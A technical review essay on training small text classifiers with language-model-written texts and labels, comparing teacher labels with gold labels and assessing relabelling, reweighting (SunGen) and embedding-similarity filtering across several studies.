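Changing the teacher made little difference. Without seed examples, BERT's macro-F1 on humour was 51.5% when trained on texts from GPT-2 Large, 57.2% with Llama 2 7B and 56.0% with GPT-3.5-turbo. For news topics, the three scores were within 3 points of each other. All three teachers are weak by 2026 standards, so these results provide little evidence about whether a current frontier model would do better.

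### Real texts with a teacher's labels

When the teacher only labels real texts, any performance the student loses comes from the labels alone. Lu and Smith tested this setup on four datasets, using the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 as teachers. Each prompt contained three labelled examples. The student was RoBERTa-base, trained on at most 5,000 texts. The scores below are averages over five runs, and each cell gives accuracy, then macro-F1, as percentages.

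| Dataset | Gold labels | Qwen2.5 3B labels | Qwen2.5 7B labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 93.8 / 93.8 | 93.3 / 93.3 | 93.0 / 92.9 |
| Ecommerce (product categories) | 96.3 / 96.2 | 66.1 / 66.6 | 92.7 / 92.9 |
| Manifestos (political stance) | 83.6 / 79.4 | 66.0 / 41.9 | 71.5 / 60.6 |
| Toxic (hateful or offensive tweets) | 91.1 / 75.2 | 86.9 / 65.2 | 83.9 / 56.5 |

Training on the teacher's labels instead of human labels lowered performance on IMDB by less than a point. On Ecommerce, labels from the 3B teacher lowered accuracy by 30 points. Labels from the larger 7B teacher recovered 27 of those points, despite the paper's claim that the larger teacher "fails to bridge this gap".

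On Toxic, labels from the larger 7B teacher produced a worse student than labels from the 3B teacher. The 3-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance, because results with the 7B labels varied a lot from run to run. The 9-point difference in macro-F1 is harder to attribute to chance.

Performance fell most on rare classes. On Toxic, which is very unbalanced, using the 7B model's labels instead of human ones lowered accuracy by 7 points but macro-F1 by 19. Lu and Smith read the errors and found that both the teacher and the student did consistently worse on the minority classes.

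The students' predictions also varied between training runs. With gold labels, all five runs gave the same answer on 82% of the Manifestos test texts. This fell to 50% with the 3B labels and 30% with the 7B labels, so with the 7B labels the predicted stance for most texts depended on which run the builder kept. The paper concludes that a larger teacher doesn't reduce this instability, though on Toxic the share of texts with the same answer in all five runs was higher with the 7B labels (77%) than with the 3B labels (47%).

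The 5,000-text cap limits the evidence for the early plateaus that Lu and Smith reported, and they took one of their two learning curves from an earlier study.

A larger experiment shows roughly where such a plateau can occur. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024) had GPT-4o sort news articles in Catalan, Croatian, Greek and Slovenian into 17 topics. The student, a multilingual relative of BERT called XLM-RoBERTa, scored a macro-F1 of 69.2% with 1,000 labelled articles and 71.6% with 5,000. After 15,000, it levelled off within a point of GPT-4o's 73.1%.

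GPT-4o agreed with each of two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, so that score is less disappointing than it looks. GPT-4o and the annotators all had trouble with the category "Economy, business and finance". Labelling 29,000 articles cost about €230 and took six hours. Kuzman and Ljubešić had no human-labelled training set, so their experiment can't show how much performance the student model lost by learning from GPT-4o instead of people.

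### Replacing doubtful labels with gold ones

Lu and Smith tried two ways to repair the 7B labels. Both pick out the labels most likely to be wrong and replace them with gold labels.

The entropy method ranks texts by how uncertain the teacher was. If p(y|x) is the probability the teacher gives to class y for text x, the entropy is:

H(Y|x) = −Σ_y p(y|x) log p(y|x)

Entropy is highest when the teacher model gives every class the same probability, and zero when it gives one class a probability of 1. The researchers replaced the labels that had the highest entropy, testing cut-offs of 5% and 25% of the texts. The ensemble method instead labels each text several times with different examples in the prompt, and replaces the label if the answer changes.

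| Dataset and measure | 7B labels | Entropy method | Ensemble method | All gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecommerce, accuracy | 92.7 | 91.8 | 95.1 | 96.3 |
| Ecommerce, macro-F1 | 92.9 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| Manifestos, accuracy | 71.5 | 71.1 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| Manifestos, macro-F1 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| Toxic, accuracy | 83.9 | 81.6 | 89.2 | 91.1 |
| Toxic, macro-F1 | 56.5 | 61.4 | 74.1 | 75.2 |

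The share of the gap that a repair closes is its gain over the unrepaired labels divided by the gain from using only gold labels. For the ensemble method on Ecommerce, that is (95.14 − 92.74) / (96.26 − 92.74), or 68% of the accuracy gap. The method closed 84% of the accuracy gap on Manifestos and 73% on Toxic. It closed more than 90% of the macro-F1 gap on the two unbalanced datasets.

The entropy method gave lower accuracy than the unrepaired labels on all three datasets. Correcting labels seems unlikely to make a student worse, and the drops on Manifestos and Toxic are small compared with the variation between runs, so the method may have had no effect on accuracy there. It did raise macro-F1 on both. The method misses errors that the teacher is confident about. If Qwen is 99% sure that "where is my new card?" reports a lost card, its prediction has almost no entropy and nobody checks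 the label. The ensemble method catches such a mistake if the teacher's answer changes with the examples in the prompt, but not if the teacher gives the same wrong answer every time.

Compared with these results, the paper's introduction understates the benefits of the ensemble method and overstates those of the entropy method. It says that the two methods recover "only 60–75%" of the gap and that neither makes training more stable. But with the ensemble method, the share of Manifestos texts on which all five runs agreed rose from 30% to 82%, the same as with gold labels. On Ecommerce it rose from 69% to 96%. It stayed the same only on Toxic, where overall accuracy still varied much less between runs.

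The comparison also doesn't account for the number of gold labels used. The results don't include how many answers changed between prompts, so the ensemble method may have won partly by using more human labels. If a fifth of 5,000 texts needed a gold label, the builder would have 1,000 of them, and should first check how well a student model does when trained on those alone.

### Students that score higher than their teacher

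The title of *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* seems to contradict Lu and Smith. Pecher and colleagues had Llama-3 70B write training texts for classifying sentiment, topics and intents in 11 languages, and sarcasm in English. They trained XLM-RoBERTa and three small language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on these texts. As few as 50 generated texts were typically enough for a trained model to outperform Llama-3 70B. When trained on all the texts, XLM-RoBERTa beat Llama-3 70B by an average of 13 points in low-resource languages, such as Welsh and Telugu, and by 5 or 6 in English and German.

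Results varied a lot by task. On intent classification, students beat the teacher by up to 40 points in the low-resource languages. On sentiment, XLM-RoBERTa never beat the teacher, and it scored 5 points lower in English and German. Language models are trained on so much sentiment classification that a student has little room to improve on them. On English sarcasm, the student's macro-F1 was 12 points higher than the teacher's.

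The comparison favours the students, though. Llama-3 70B was given ten human-labelled seed examples for each of the ten intents (100 per language) when it wrote the training data, but none when it acted as the classifier. Some of the students' advantage may come from those examples, and the teacher might have kept more of its lead with the same examples in its prompt.

Pecher and colleagues also compared generated texts with human-labelled ones, and their results agreed with Lu and Smith's. For XLM-RoBERTa, the two kinds of data were about equally useful up to 100 texts. After that, human data kept raising accuracy while generated data added less and less. At 400 texts the gap was up to 10 points in languages with few or moderate resources and up to 5 in English and German. Generated data also led to more failed runs, in which the student did worse than guessing. The researchers blame a lack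 of variety in the generated texts and note that they did nothing in their prompts to encourage variety.

How well a teacher model performs a task is a poor guide to how useful its text is as training data. Li, Bonatti and colleagues (2024), in *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared GPT-3.5-turbo, the teacher, with RoBERTa students trained on 1,000 texts it had written. On movie-review sentiment, the teacher's F1 was 95.6% and the student's was 84.5%. The teacher also scored higher on news topics, product ratings and yes-or-no questions about a passage. But the student scored higher on emotions in tweets, with 40.4% against the teacher's 30.0%.

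The student also outscored the teacher on RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, by 57.4% to 34.5%. Always giving the same answer would score about 33%, so the teacher's prompt probably failed. The comparison also favours the teacher, because it uses the teacher's best prompt but the student's average over five ways of generating data.

Adding 100 real examples to the generated ones raised the student models' scores on all six tasks. Generated texts helped most when real ones were scarce. With 100 real examples, they improved results by 3% to 26%. With 1,000, they improved results by less than 5% on four tasks and did not improve them on the other two.

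A student can also match one trained on human labels by learning from far more data. *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling* (Horych, Mandl and colleagues, 2025) combined the votes of three open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, to label news sentences for biased wording. The resulting balanced set had 48,330 sentences, compared with about 4,000 in the main expert-labelled set. A RoBERTa student trained on these labels beat all three teachers by 5 to 9 points on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones. Depending on the test set, it came close to or outperformed a student trained on human labels. It found more of the biased sentences than the student trained on human labels, but it raised more false alarms and performed worse when the researchers altered the wording of the test sentences.

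### What stronger teachers have changed

The gap has narrowed most where the texts are real and the classes are fairly clear. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), four BERT-type students trained only on a language model's labels kept about 98% of the F1 they reached with human labels. The loss looks larger when measured by errors. For CTI-BERT, the student with the largest gap, F1 fell from 95.4% to 93.1%, while the share of tweets it got wrong rose by about half, from 5.6% to 8.6%. The exact size of that increase is uncertain because the test set had only 400 tweets.

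The loss is similar on a harder labelling task. Economists use a dataset of 12,000 news articles that experts labelled by whether they discuss uncertainty about economic policy. *Beyond Keywords* (Trust, 2026) combined labels from five open models of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. BERT's F1 was 74.7% with the experts' labels and 71.3% with the combined ones, and RoBERTa's was 73.5% and 71.9%. Trained on the combined labels, both students scored higher than the labels did, which had an F1 of 70.8%. Trust trained only the last layers of each student, which limits what it can learn from any labels and may have made the difference between the two sources look smaller.

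*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found no loss from training on GPT's labels for hate speech, even though the task is subjective. Students trained on 3,800 TikTok comments labelled by GPT matched or slightly beat students trained on the same number of human labels. With 24,774 GPT labels, which cost a tenth as much as the 3,800 human ones, three of the four students scored 2 to 5 points higher in macro-F1 than with the human labels, while the fourth scored lower.

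The same three students also did better on the rare class, with an F1 of 64% to 66% compared with 57% to 60% for human labels. Lu and Smith found the reverse on Toxic. The difference may be due to the stronger teacher, or to the larger training set, which would contain many more examples of the rare class. Labels from a Qwen model gave slightly worse results than human labels with 3,800 examples and roughly equal results at the larger size.

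The evidence is less favourable when the teacher also writes the texts. *RadAnnotate* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger student than BERT, to label medical terms in radiology reports. With equal amounts of data, training on generated reports gave results very close to training on real ones for the clearer types of term, but small gaps remained for more variable types, such as findings that are definitely present. Adding generated reports to a full set of real ones slightly lowered performance on three of the four types.

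Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, still found large losses with recent open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They trained RoBERTa-large on either human data or the same amount of generated data. On movie reviews labelled with five grades of sentiment, accuracy was 58.1% with human data and between 38% and 43% with texts from Llama-3.1, Olmo-3, Qwen-3 or Gemma-3. On tweets that can express several emotions, the Jaccard score (the number of emotions in both the predicted and correct sets divided by the number in either) was 59.0% with human data and 26% to 41% with generated data.

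The generated texts may have been too easy. Lago and colleagues tracked how quickly RoBERTa learned each training text, and most of the generated sets for these two tasks were easier to learn than the human ones. The largest Gemma-3 model, with 27 billion parameters, produced almost no difficult examples for the emotion task. Training on clear-cut joy and anger gives a student model few examples of the mixed feelings in real tweets. The models also repeated themselves so often that the researchers sometimes had to generate up to 25 times as many texts as they kept.

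These teachers are small by the standards of late 2026, and a frontier model might write more varied and difficult texts. The most useful test would repeat the 2023 comparison on humour, sarcasm and emotions with a frontier model as the teacher. Until someone runs it, the best evidence that stronger teachers have closed the gap comes from studies where they labelled human-written texts.

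## Relabelling and reweighting the data by machine

A builder can repair generated training data automatically, either by having a language model relabel each finished text or by keeping the labels and changing how much each text counts in training. Both approaches can deal with scattered mistakes, but a mistake that the teacher makes consistently tends to survive unless another source of labels contradicts it.

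### Why a second reading catches mistakes

A model can correct its own work because writing a text and classifying it are different tasks. A prompt for a text about topping up by card often mentions only that class, and the result may fit "failed top-up" better. A classification prompt names several classes, so the model can compare how well the text fits each one. Even GPT-3 was better at telling similar intents apart than at writing texts for them.

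Whether relabelling helps depends on how good the labels already are. Let f be the share of correct labels, a the chance that the second reading confirms a correct label, and c the chance that it fixes a wrong one. After relabelling, the share of correct labels is:

fa + (1 − f)c

If 88% of the labels are correct at the start, and the classifier keeps 95% of the correct labels and fixes 70% of the wrong ones, the share of correct labels rises to 92%. But if 97% had been correct at the start, the same classifier would lower the share to about 94%, because it would spoil more labels than it fixed.

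Even a weak model can improve its own labels. In *UNIGEN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, write positive and negative texts and then relabel them. A DistilBERT student averaged 73.2% on seven sentiment datasets without relabelling and 74.5% with it. The average rose to 75.7% when they stored the model's probabilities (say, 81% positive and 19% negative) instead of a single label. The student can learn from these soft labels which texts are lukewarm. Choi and colleagues also discarded texts whose new label had too low a probability, which may explain part of the gain.

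### PromptMix

PromptMix, which prompts a language model for texts that mix two classes, depends on relabelling. Sahu and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo write each batch of texts from a random group of up to four classes, then relabel each text by choosing among the five classes whose examples were most similar to it. They then trained DistilBERT or BERT on the relabelled texts and two real examples per class.

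Using the five closest classes makes the second reading more demanding than the first. A random group of four might contain "topping up by card" alongside age limits and cash machines, whereas the five closest classes will probably include failed top-ups. Sahu and colleagues kept the list short because GPT-3.5-turbo classified less well with long prompts. However, the model can't choose the right class if that class isn't among the five.

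The table gives DistilBERT's percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs. The "ordinary" texts came from the same kind of prompt without the instruction to mix classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary texts | Ordinary texts, relabelled | Mixed texts | Mixed texts, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 73.1 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 79.7 |
| TREC6 (types of question) | 65.4 | 66.2 | 60.6 | 68.7 |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 85.4 | 87.8 | 77.5 | 89.9 |
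| Twitter complaints | 64.6 | 71.5 | 61.8 | 75.3 |

Before relabelling, mixing the classes made the student worse on all four datasets, by almost 8 points on SUBJ. After relabelling, the mixed texts produced the best student on all four, so these hard examples helped only once they had better labels. On Banking77, though, most of the improvement came from relabelling alone, which raised the score of the student trained on ordinary texts by 5.3 points. Mixing added another 1.3.

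GPT-3.5-turbo changed the labels of 42% of the mixed SUBJ texts and only 6% of the ordinary ones. On Banking77, the shares were 34% and 22%. It moved "I just tried topping up my account with my card and it didn't work" from "topping up by card" to "failed top-up", two labels that GPT-3 had confused. Less convincingly, it moved a complaint about a card being declined during a top-up to "declined card payment", although "failed top-up" seems to fit at least as well.

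The student's score depends heavily on the labeller. On TREC6, BERT reached 73.7% accuracy when GPT-3.5-turbo wrote and labelled the training data, while GPT-3.5-turbo scored 74.4% when it classified the test questions itself. When GPT-4 did both jobs, BERT reached 86.2%, against 88.2% for GPT-4. But better labels can't make up for missing kinds of text. On Twitter complaints, BERT scored 10 points lower than GPT-3.5-turbo, and Sahu and colleagues suspect that two examples per class were too few to show how varied real complaints are.

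A builder may get slightly worse results than these, because the team chose its training settings using full human-labelled validation sets, which someone with two examples per class wouldn't have.

### Errors that both readings share

Instead of replacing labels, a builder can keep only the texts on which two readings agree. Let s be the chance that the second reading repeats a wrong label. Among the texts that remain, the share of correct labels is:

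fa / (fa + (1 − f)s)

With f = 88% and a = 95% as before, fidelity rises to 99% if s is 5%, but only to 92% if s is 60%. A high s is likely when the same model writes the text and checks the labels. For example, if a model treats "How do I locate my card?" as a report of a lost card, it may write that query for the "lost card" class and then confirm the label.

Khan and Misri's results give an idea of how many wrong labels can pass an agreement check. Qwen had written all their test texts and checked them in this way, but a model from another family disputed 3.5% of the labels that passed. The rate was about 1% for sentiment and almost 6% for a task with twelve support topics.

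The student model, Laya, differed from the stored label on 39.9% of the disputed texts and 12.2% of the rest. Laya may have been right on some of these texts because Qwen had mislabelled them, and others are probably ambiguous. No person judged which model was right. Even so, a second model picks out a small group of texts worth rechecking.

A labeller that had no part in writing the texts can help a lot. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) tested this on the task of deciding whether a summary is factually consistent with its article. They took 100,000 examples from Falsesum, an older method that edits human summaries to introduce factual errors. The edits often fail to introduce an error, and the team estimated that 83.5% of the labels were correct.

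FLAN-PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, relabelled the examples. The researchers scored students by ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that a student rates a random consistent summary above a random inconsistent one. Relabelling raised the score from 80.8 to 85.3 for T5-11B and from 73.5 to 78.9 for the much smaller T5-base. Both students also trained on human-labelled data for a related task.

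Taking a vote among several models works well only if they make different mistakes. If three models each mislabel 10% of texts independently in a two-class task, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If each still mislabels 10%, but all three are wrong on the same 6% of texts and make their other mistakes independently, the majority is wrong on about 6.5%. The second case is probably more realistic, since Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 confused similar classes on SemEval. Votes can still produce useful labels. In 2026, BERT trained on Trust's five-model labels for economic news scored only about 3 points of F1 lower than BERT trained on the experts' labels.

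### SunGen

Reweighting keeps every label unchanged but reduces the influence of texts that seem to harm the student. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2022) introduced a reweighting method called SunGen in *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning*. They had trained small students on movie reviews written by GPT-2 XL and noticed that accuracy on the training set kept rising, while accuracy on real reviews began to fall after a few passes through the data because the students were memorising wrong labels.

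SunGen gives each text a weight w_i between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5, and learns the weights through two nested optimisations. The inner one trains the student's parameters θ on N generated texts with weighted cross-entropy:

θ̂(w) = argmin_θ (1/N) Σ_i w_i ℓ_CE(x_i, y_i; θ)

The outer one tests that student on M other generated texts and adjusts the weights to reduce its loss there:

w* = argmin_w (1/M) Σ_j ℓ_robust(x_j, y_j; θ̂(w))

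If the student does better on the second set when a training text counts for less, the program lowers that text's weight. It alternates between the two steps 50 times.

The second set also contains wrong labels, so the outer loss has to tolerate them. Gao and colleagues used reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the label and the prediction and replaces log 0 with a negative constant A. For a text with the stored label y, it reduces to:

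ℓ_RCE = −A(1 − P̂(y|x))

The sum of reverse cross-entropy over all K possible labels is always −A(K − 1), whatever the student predicts. Ghosh and colleagues had proved that losses with such a constant sum tolerate evenly scattered label errors. Reverse cross-entropy also has an upper limit, which is 4 when A = −4. Ordinary cross-entropy, by contrast, is 4.6 when the student gives the stored label a probability of 0.01 and 9.2 when it gives 0.0001, so a few wrong labels can dominate the average.

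When Gao and colleagues trained the student directly with the robust loss, the student hardly learned, apparently because the loss is almost flat over a wide range of parameter values. Using the loss only to set the weights avoids this problem.

SunGen raised the average accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of network with about 7 million parameters, from 74.4% to 81.6% across eight datasets. DistilBERT rose from 83.2% to 86.0%. With human-labelled data, the LSTM averaged 86.9% and DistilBERT 92.3%. The researchers suggest that DistilBERT gained less from SunGen because its pretraining already makes it more resistant to wrong labels. An LSTM trained on 20,000 reviews that SunGen chose from a million scored 80.0% on IMDB, compared with 78.3% for one trained on the full million.

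Later groups got worse results with SunGen. With DistilBERT on IMDB, Choi and colleagues measured a gain of 1.5 points, compared with 5.1 in the original paper. Their scores were also lower than the original ones, by about 15 points without SunGen and 19 points with it, so the two set-ups must have differed in some important way. In *SYNTHESIZRR*, Divekar and Durrett (2024) cut SunGen's published IMDB set to 6,000 texts, and DistilBERT scored 84.9%, compared with 89.4% in the original experiment with 200,000. They suspect that the data SunGen selects suits the particular student model used to select it, but the smaller dataset could also explain the drop.

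### What SunGen assumes

SunGen's guarantee requires the correct label to be more common than any wrong one for every kind of text, not just on average. A teacher that labels 70% of queries about a new card as "lost card" breaks this condition. The held-back set contains the same mistake, so a student that repeats it gets a lower outer loss, and SunGen may even reduce the weights of the 30% that are correct.

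The other main assumption concerns coverage. Gao and colleagues assume that some set of weights can turn the generated distribution into the real one:

P_real(x, y) = w(x, y)P_generated(x, y)

Reweighting assumes that the teacher has some chance of generating any text the classifier will be used on. Some researchers consider this reasonable because language models write such a wide range of text. Weights can make rare texts count for more, but if the teacher never writes in a customer's dialect, there are no texts in that dialect to reweight.

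A few hundred gold labels can relax the first assumption. Kuo and colleagues argue that learning a separate weight for every text becomes impractical for large datasets, and calculate the weights directly instead:

w = P̂′(y|x) / Q̂(y|x)

P̂′ comes from a classifier trained on 200 to 400 real texts, and Q̂ from one trained on the generated set. In the card example, Q̂ gives "lost card" 0.7 and "card arrival" 0.3. If P̂′ gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the wrongly labelled texts get a weight of 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, and the correctly labelled ones get 0.8/0.3, or 2.67. The weighted shares are then 20% and 80%, and the student learns the correct answer. A second version of the method replaces Q̂ with the student's own current probability, so that texts it has already learned get less weight.

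This only works if the classifier trained on real texts is right about the card queries, and it has only about four examples per intent (300 across 77 intents). Reweighting also requires some correct labels. If the teacher had labelled every one of these queries "lost card", the builder would have to relabel them. Kuo and colleagues' method outperformed ordinary cross-entropy. But on two of their tasks, ordinary training on more than 3,000 generated texts did worse than training on the few hundred real ones, so a builder should first try training on the real texts alone.

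### Why cleaner labels may not help

In *TrueTeacher*, filtering out wrong labels did not improve the student. In a human check of 100 examples, 20% of FLAN-PaLM's "consistent" labels were wrong, but only 2% of its "inconsistent" ones were. Gekhman and colleagues therefore asked the model whether it was sure about each "consistent" label and dropped the example if it answered no. This removed 15% of the data and, by their estimate, raised label accuracy by about 5%. The student, T5-11B, scored 86.0 with the filter and 86.4 without it.

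They suggest that the labels, 89% of which were correct, were already good enough and that the wrong ones did the student little harm. But in another test, when they flipped enough labels to add 5.5 percentage points of error, T5-11B lost 0.9 points and T5-base lost 2.8. They report the filter's effect only for T5-11B, so the filter might have helped a student closer to BERT's size.

Filtering can also make a dataset too easy. Divekar and Durrett compared two ways of generating texts with Llama-2 13B. The first used a standard prompt with 32 real examples. The second gave the model a different retrieved document each time, such as a product description, and asked the model to turn it into a text of the required class. They measured label fidelity with an oracle and used DeBERTa-v3-large as the student.

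| Task | Fidelity, standard prompt | Fidelity, retrieved documents | Student's accuracy, standard prompt | Student's accuracy, retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News topics | 92.4 | 86.9 | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Headline topics | 85.9 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Product categories | 88.1 | 72.1 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| Partisan news | 71.3 | 78.6 | 74.5 | 78.5 |
| Humour | 71.7 | 90.7 | 88.4 | 90.2 |
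| Review sentiment | 94.8 | 94.8 | 90.9 | 91.0 |

On product categories, fidelity was 16 points lower with retrieved documents, yet the student scored almost 4 points higher. On headlines, a 12-point drop in fidelity lowered the student's score by less than half a point. But on humour and partisan news, the set with higher fidelity also produced the better student. Fidelity matters, but it's a poor way to choose between two sets of texts that differ in other ways.

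The product reviews from the standard prompt seem to have been unrealistically easy. The oracle's labels matched 88.1% of theirs, but only 84.8% of the human labels on real reviews. Divekar and Durrett also trained DistilBERT for six passes and recorded the probability it gave to each text's label. That probability was high and changed little for most of the reviews from the standard prompt. It varied widely for more of the reviews based on retrieved documents.

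Easy texts change the student little during training. If the student gives the stored label probability p, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that label's score is p − 1, which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. A text with p = 0.6 (slope size 0.4) therefore pushes the score 40 times as strongly as one with p = 0.99 (slope size 0.01). Easy texts are also the most likely to pass an agreement check, so a strict filter can raise fidelity partly by discarding texts near the boundaries between classes, which PromptMix keeps and relabels.

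The weights that SunGen learned show a similar pattern. Gao and colleagues used an oracle to check the labels of the 10,000 texts with the lowest weights and the 10,000 with the highest. On IMDB, the oracle's labels matched fewer than 5% of those in the lowest group and 86% of those in the highest. But on Amazon and Yelp reviews, they matched about 85% in the highest group, compared with 94% across all the generated texts. The researchers think SunGen gave high weights to difficult, informative texts. That seems plausible, though some of those texts may have wrong labels.

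Dropping easy texts is also risky. When Divekar and Durrett removed the 17% of texts whose probabilities varied least, average accuracy on the three topic tasks rose by 2.4 points for the set based on retrieved documents but fell by 27.6 points for the standard set. A loss that large may reflect failed training runs. The paper also describes the retrained student as DistilBERT but compares its scores with DeBERTa's, so the exact changes are unreliable.

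### Relabelling only the doubtful texts

Current teachers probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo did, which weakens the case for relabelling everything. A builder might instead relabel only a group of suspicious texts, of which, say, 40% have correct labels. If relabelling keeps 95% of the correct labels (a) and fixes 70% of the wrong ones (c), the share of correct labels in that group rises to 80%, and the rest of the data stays unchanged.

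*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) uses a detector to separate labels that look correct from those that look wrong. GPT-4o then relabels only the texts whose labels look wrong, using examples drawn from the rest. Because GPT-4o still gets some labels wrong, the student learns from the relabelled texts with a noise-robust loss and from the others with ordinary cross-entropy.

A student can help find suspicious labels, but only early in training. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) randomly changed about 40% of the labels in three datasets and trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa on them. After one pass through the data, its method estimated that 40% to 47% of the labels were wrong. Once the students had learned the wrong labels, most of the estimates fell to between 1% and 12%. A builder should therefore run this check after the first pass. Even then, it may miss systematic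 errors, because a student can learn a repeated mistake as quickly as a correct rule.

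## Filtering generated texts by embedding similarity

An embedding filter compares each generated text with real examples of its assigned class and keeps the text if their embeddings are similar. This removes many off-topic texts without further calls to a language model, but a text can closely resemble the real examples and still have the wrong label.

### How the filter works

The procedure has three steps:

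1. Embed the real examples (the seeds) and all the generated texts with the same embedding model, and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Score each generated text by how close it is to the seeds of the class the teacher wrote it for.
3. Keep the best-scoring texts in each class, or give texts with higher scores more weight in training.

Suppose a bank's "card arrival" class has the seed "Where is my new card?", and the teacher writes three more queries for it with these cosines:

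| Generated text | Cosine with the seed | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My new card still hasn't come" | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| "My new card came but the PIN doesn't work" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| "When will my new sofa arrive?" | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.10 |

If the builder keeps two of the three texts, the filter correctly drops the one about the sofa, which is out of scope. However, it keeps the PIN query, which is also about a new card but belongs in another class.

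Cosine and distance put the texts in the same order because, for two vectors a and b of length 1:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = 2(1 − cos(a, b))

The distance falls whenever the cosine rises, so ranking texts by cosine as well as by distance adds no information.

Weighting is a gentler alternative to dropping texts. Schindler and Ruz rescale the scores of the selected texts to run from 0 to 1, then turn each rescaled score s into a training weight:

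w = s^(1/T)

They set T to 0.5, which squares the score. With cosine as the score, the PIN query above would have s = (0.70 − 0.40)/(0.85 − 0.40) = 0.67 and a weight of 0.44, so it would count for less than half as much as a real example. The sofa query would have a weight of 0. With distance as the score, the PIN query's weight would be 0.34, so the two measures can give different weights even though they rank texts identically.

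Most classes have several seeds, so a generated text can be scored against either the nearest seed or the average of the seeds. If a class has two seeds whose embeddings are at right angles, a copy of one has a cosine of 1 with its nearest seed and 0.71 with the average. A text halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with its nearest seed and 1 with the average. The nearest-seed score therefore favours near-copies, and the average favours texts in the middle of the class, even if no real customer writes like that. Schindler and Ruz say in one place that their filter uses the nearest example and in another that it uses the class average.

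### How much the filter adds

Schindler and Ruz tested five teachers, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, with five kinds of classifier on 13 datasets. They started with 10, 25 or 50 real examples per class, had the teacher write three times as many texts as they needed, and kept the closest ones by embedding similarity. The students were simple classifiers that took embeddings as input, such as logistic regression, and none was a fine-tuned BERT.

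Their baseline was SMOTE, an older method that adds training data without writing any text. It takes the vector x of a real example and the vector x′ of one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, then creates a new vector at a random point between them:

x_new = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ between 0 and 1

Across seven of the datasets and the three linear classifiers, the weighted filter's macro-F1 averaged 2.61 points higher than SMOTE's. The gain was 4.89 points with 10 examples per class (72.1% against 67.2%), 2.17 with 25 and 0.76 with 50. It was 2.16 points for a small neural network and 1.42 for a random forest. The average gain varied little with the teacher, from 1.49 points for Kimi K2.5 to 2.31 for Gemini.

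SMOTE is a weak baseline here, because training on the real examples alone beat it by 0.64 points. The weighted filter's gain over adding no data was therefore about 2 points, and the generated texts could have produced much of that without a filter. Schindler and Ruz take this gain as evidence that selecting texts beats using them indiscriminately, but their main comparison does not include unfiltered texts.

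A separate experiment gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from the filter. Adding all the candidates improved on SMOTE by 2.22 points, and adding only the top-scoring half improved on it by 2.74. Compared with real examples alone, the generated texts contributed about 1.6 points and the filter another 0.52. That may overstate the filter's benefit, since keeping half was the best of several cut-offs the researchers tried. It could also understate the benefit if the candidates had already passed a first selection.

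Adding the bottom half of the candidates lowered the score, which shows that those texts did some harm as a group, but many of them may have been good. Schindler and Ruz therefore go too far in concluding that roughly half the candidates were harmful noise.

The filter was also tested on named entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and other things in a text. Each sentence was classed by the most common type of name in it. Adding unfiltered generated sentences raised F1 by 8.40 points over real examples alone, and filtering them added another 0.86. The filtered set did better than the unfiltered one in six of nine comparisons and worse in three, and the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

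The method lost its advantage over SMOTE when there were many classes. It beat SMOTE by 5.42 points with six classes, but scored 0.99 points lower on Banking77, which has 77 intents, and about the same on CLINC150, which has 150. Schindler and Ruz suggest that distance separates classes less well when there are more of them, because each occupies a smaller region. The filter may not be the only cause, since unfiltered GPT-3 texts had also added almost nothing on Banking77.

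Gains were largest for the classes the student handled worst. With ten examples per class, F1 for "anger" in an emotion dataset rose from 27.8% to 44.6%, while F1 for "sadness" rose by only a point. However, weak classes have more room to improve, and the link between difficulty and gain was not significant across the 13 classes analysed.

All these students used the same embeddings as the filter, which may make the filter look more effective than it is. Texts that pass the filter form tighter clusters in those embeddings, and a linear classifier can separate tight clusters easily. Repeating the work with other embedding models gave 90.5% agreement, but a BERT student that learns its own representation might gain less from the filter.

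### Filtering a million safety prompts

The largest reported effect comes from a study of guardrails, which are classifiers that flag unsafe requests to a chatbot. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) generated a million safe and unsafe requests and trained a language model with 300 million parameters to classify them. They then removed generated requests whose cosine similarity to real validation examples was below 0.60.

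On ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot, F1 rose from 55% with training on all million generated requests to 77% with training on only the filtered ones. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds, rose from 0.56 to 0.79.

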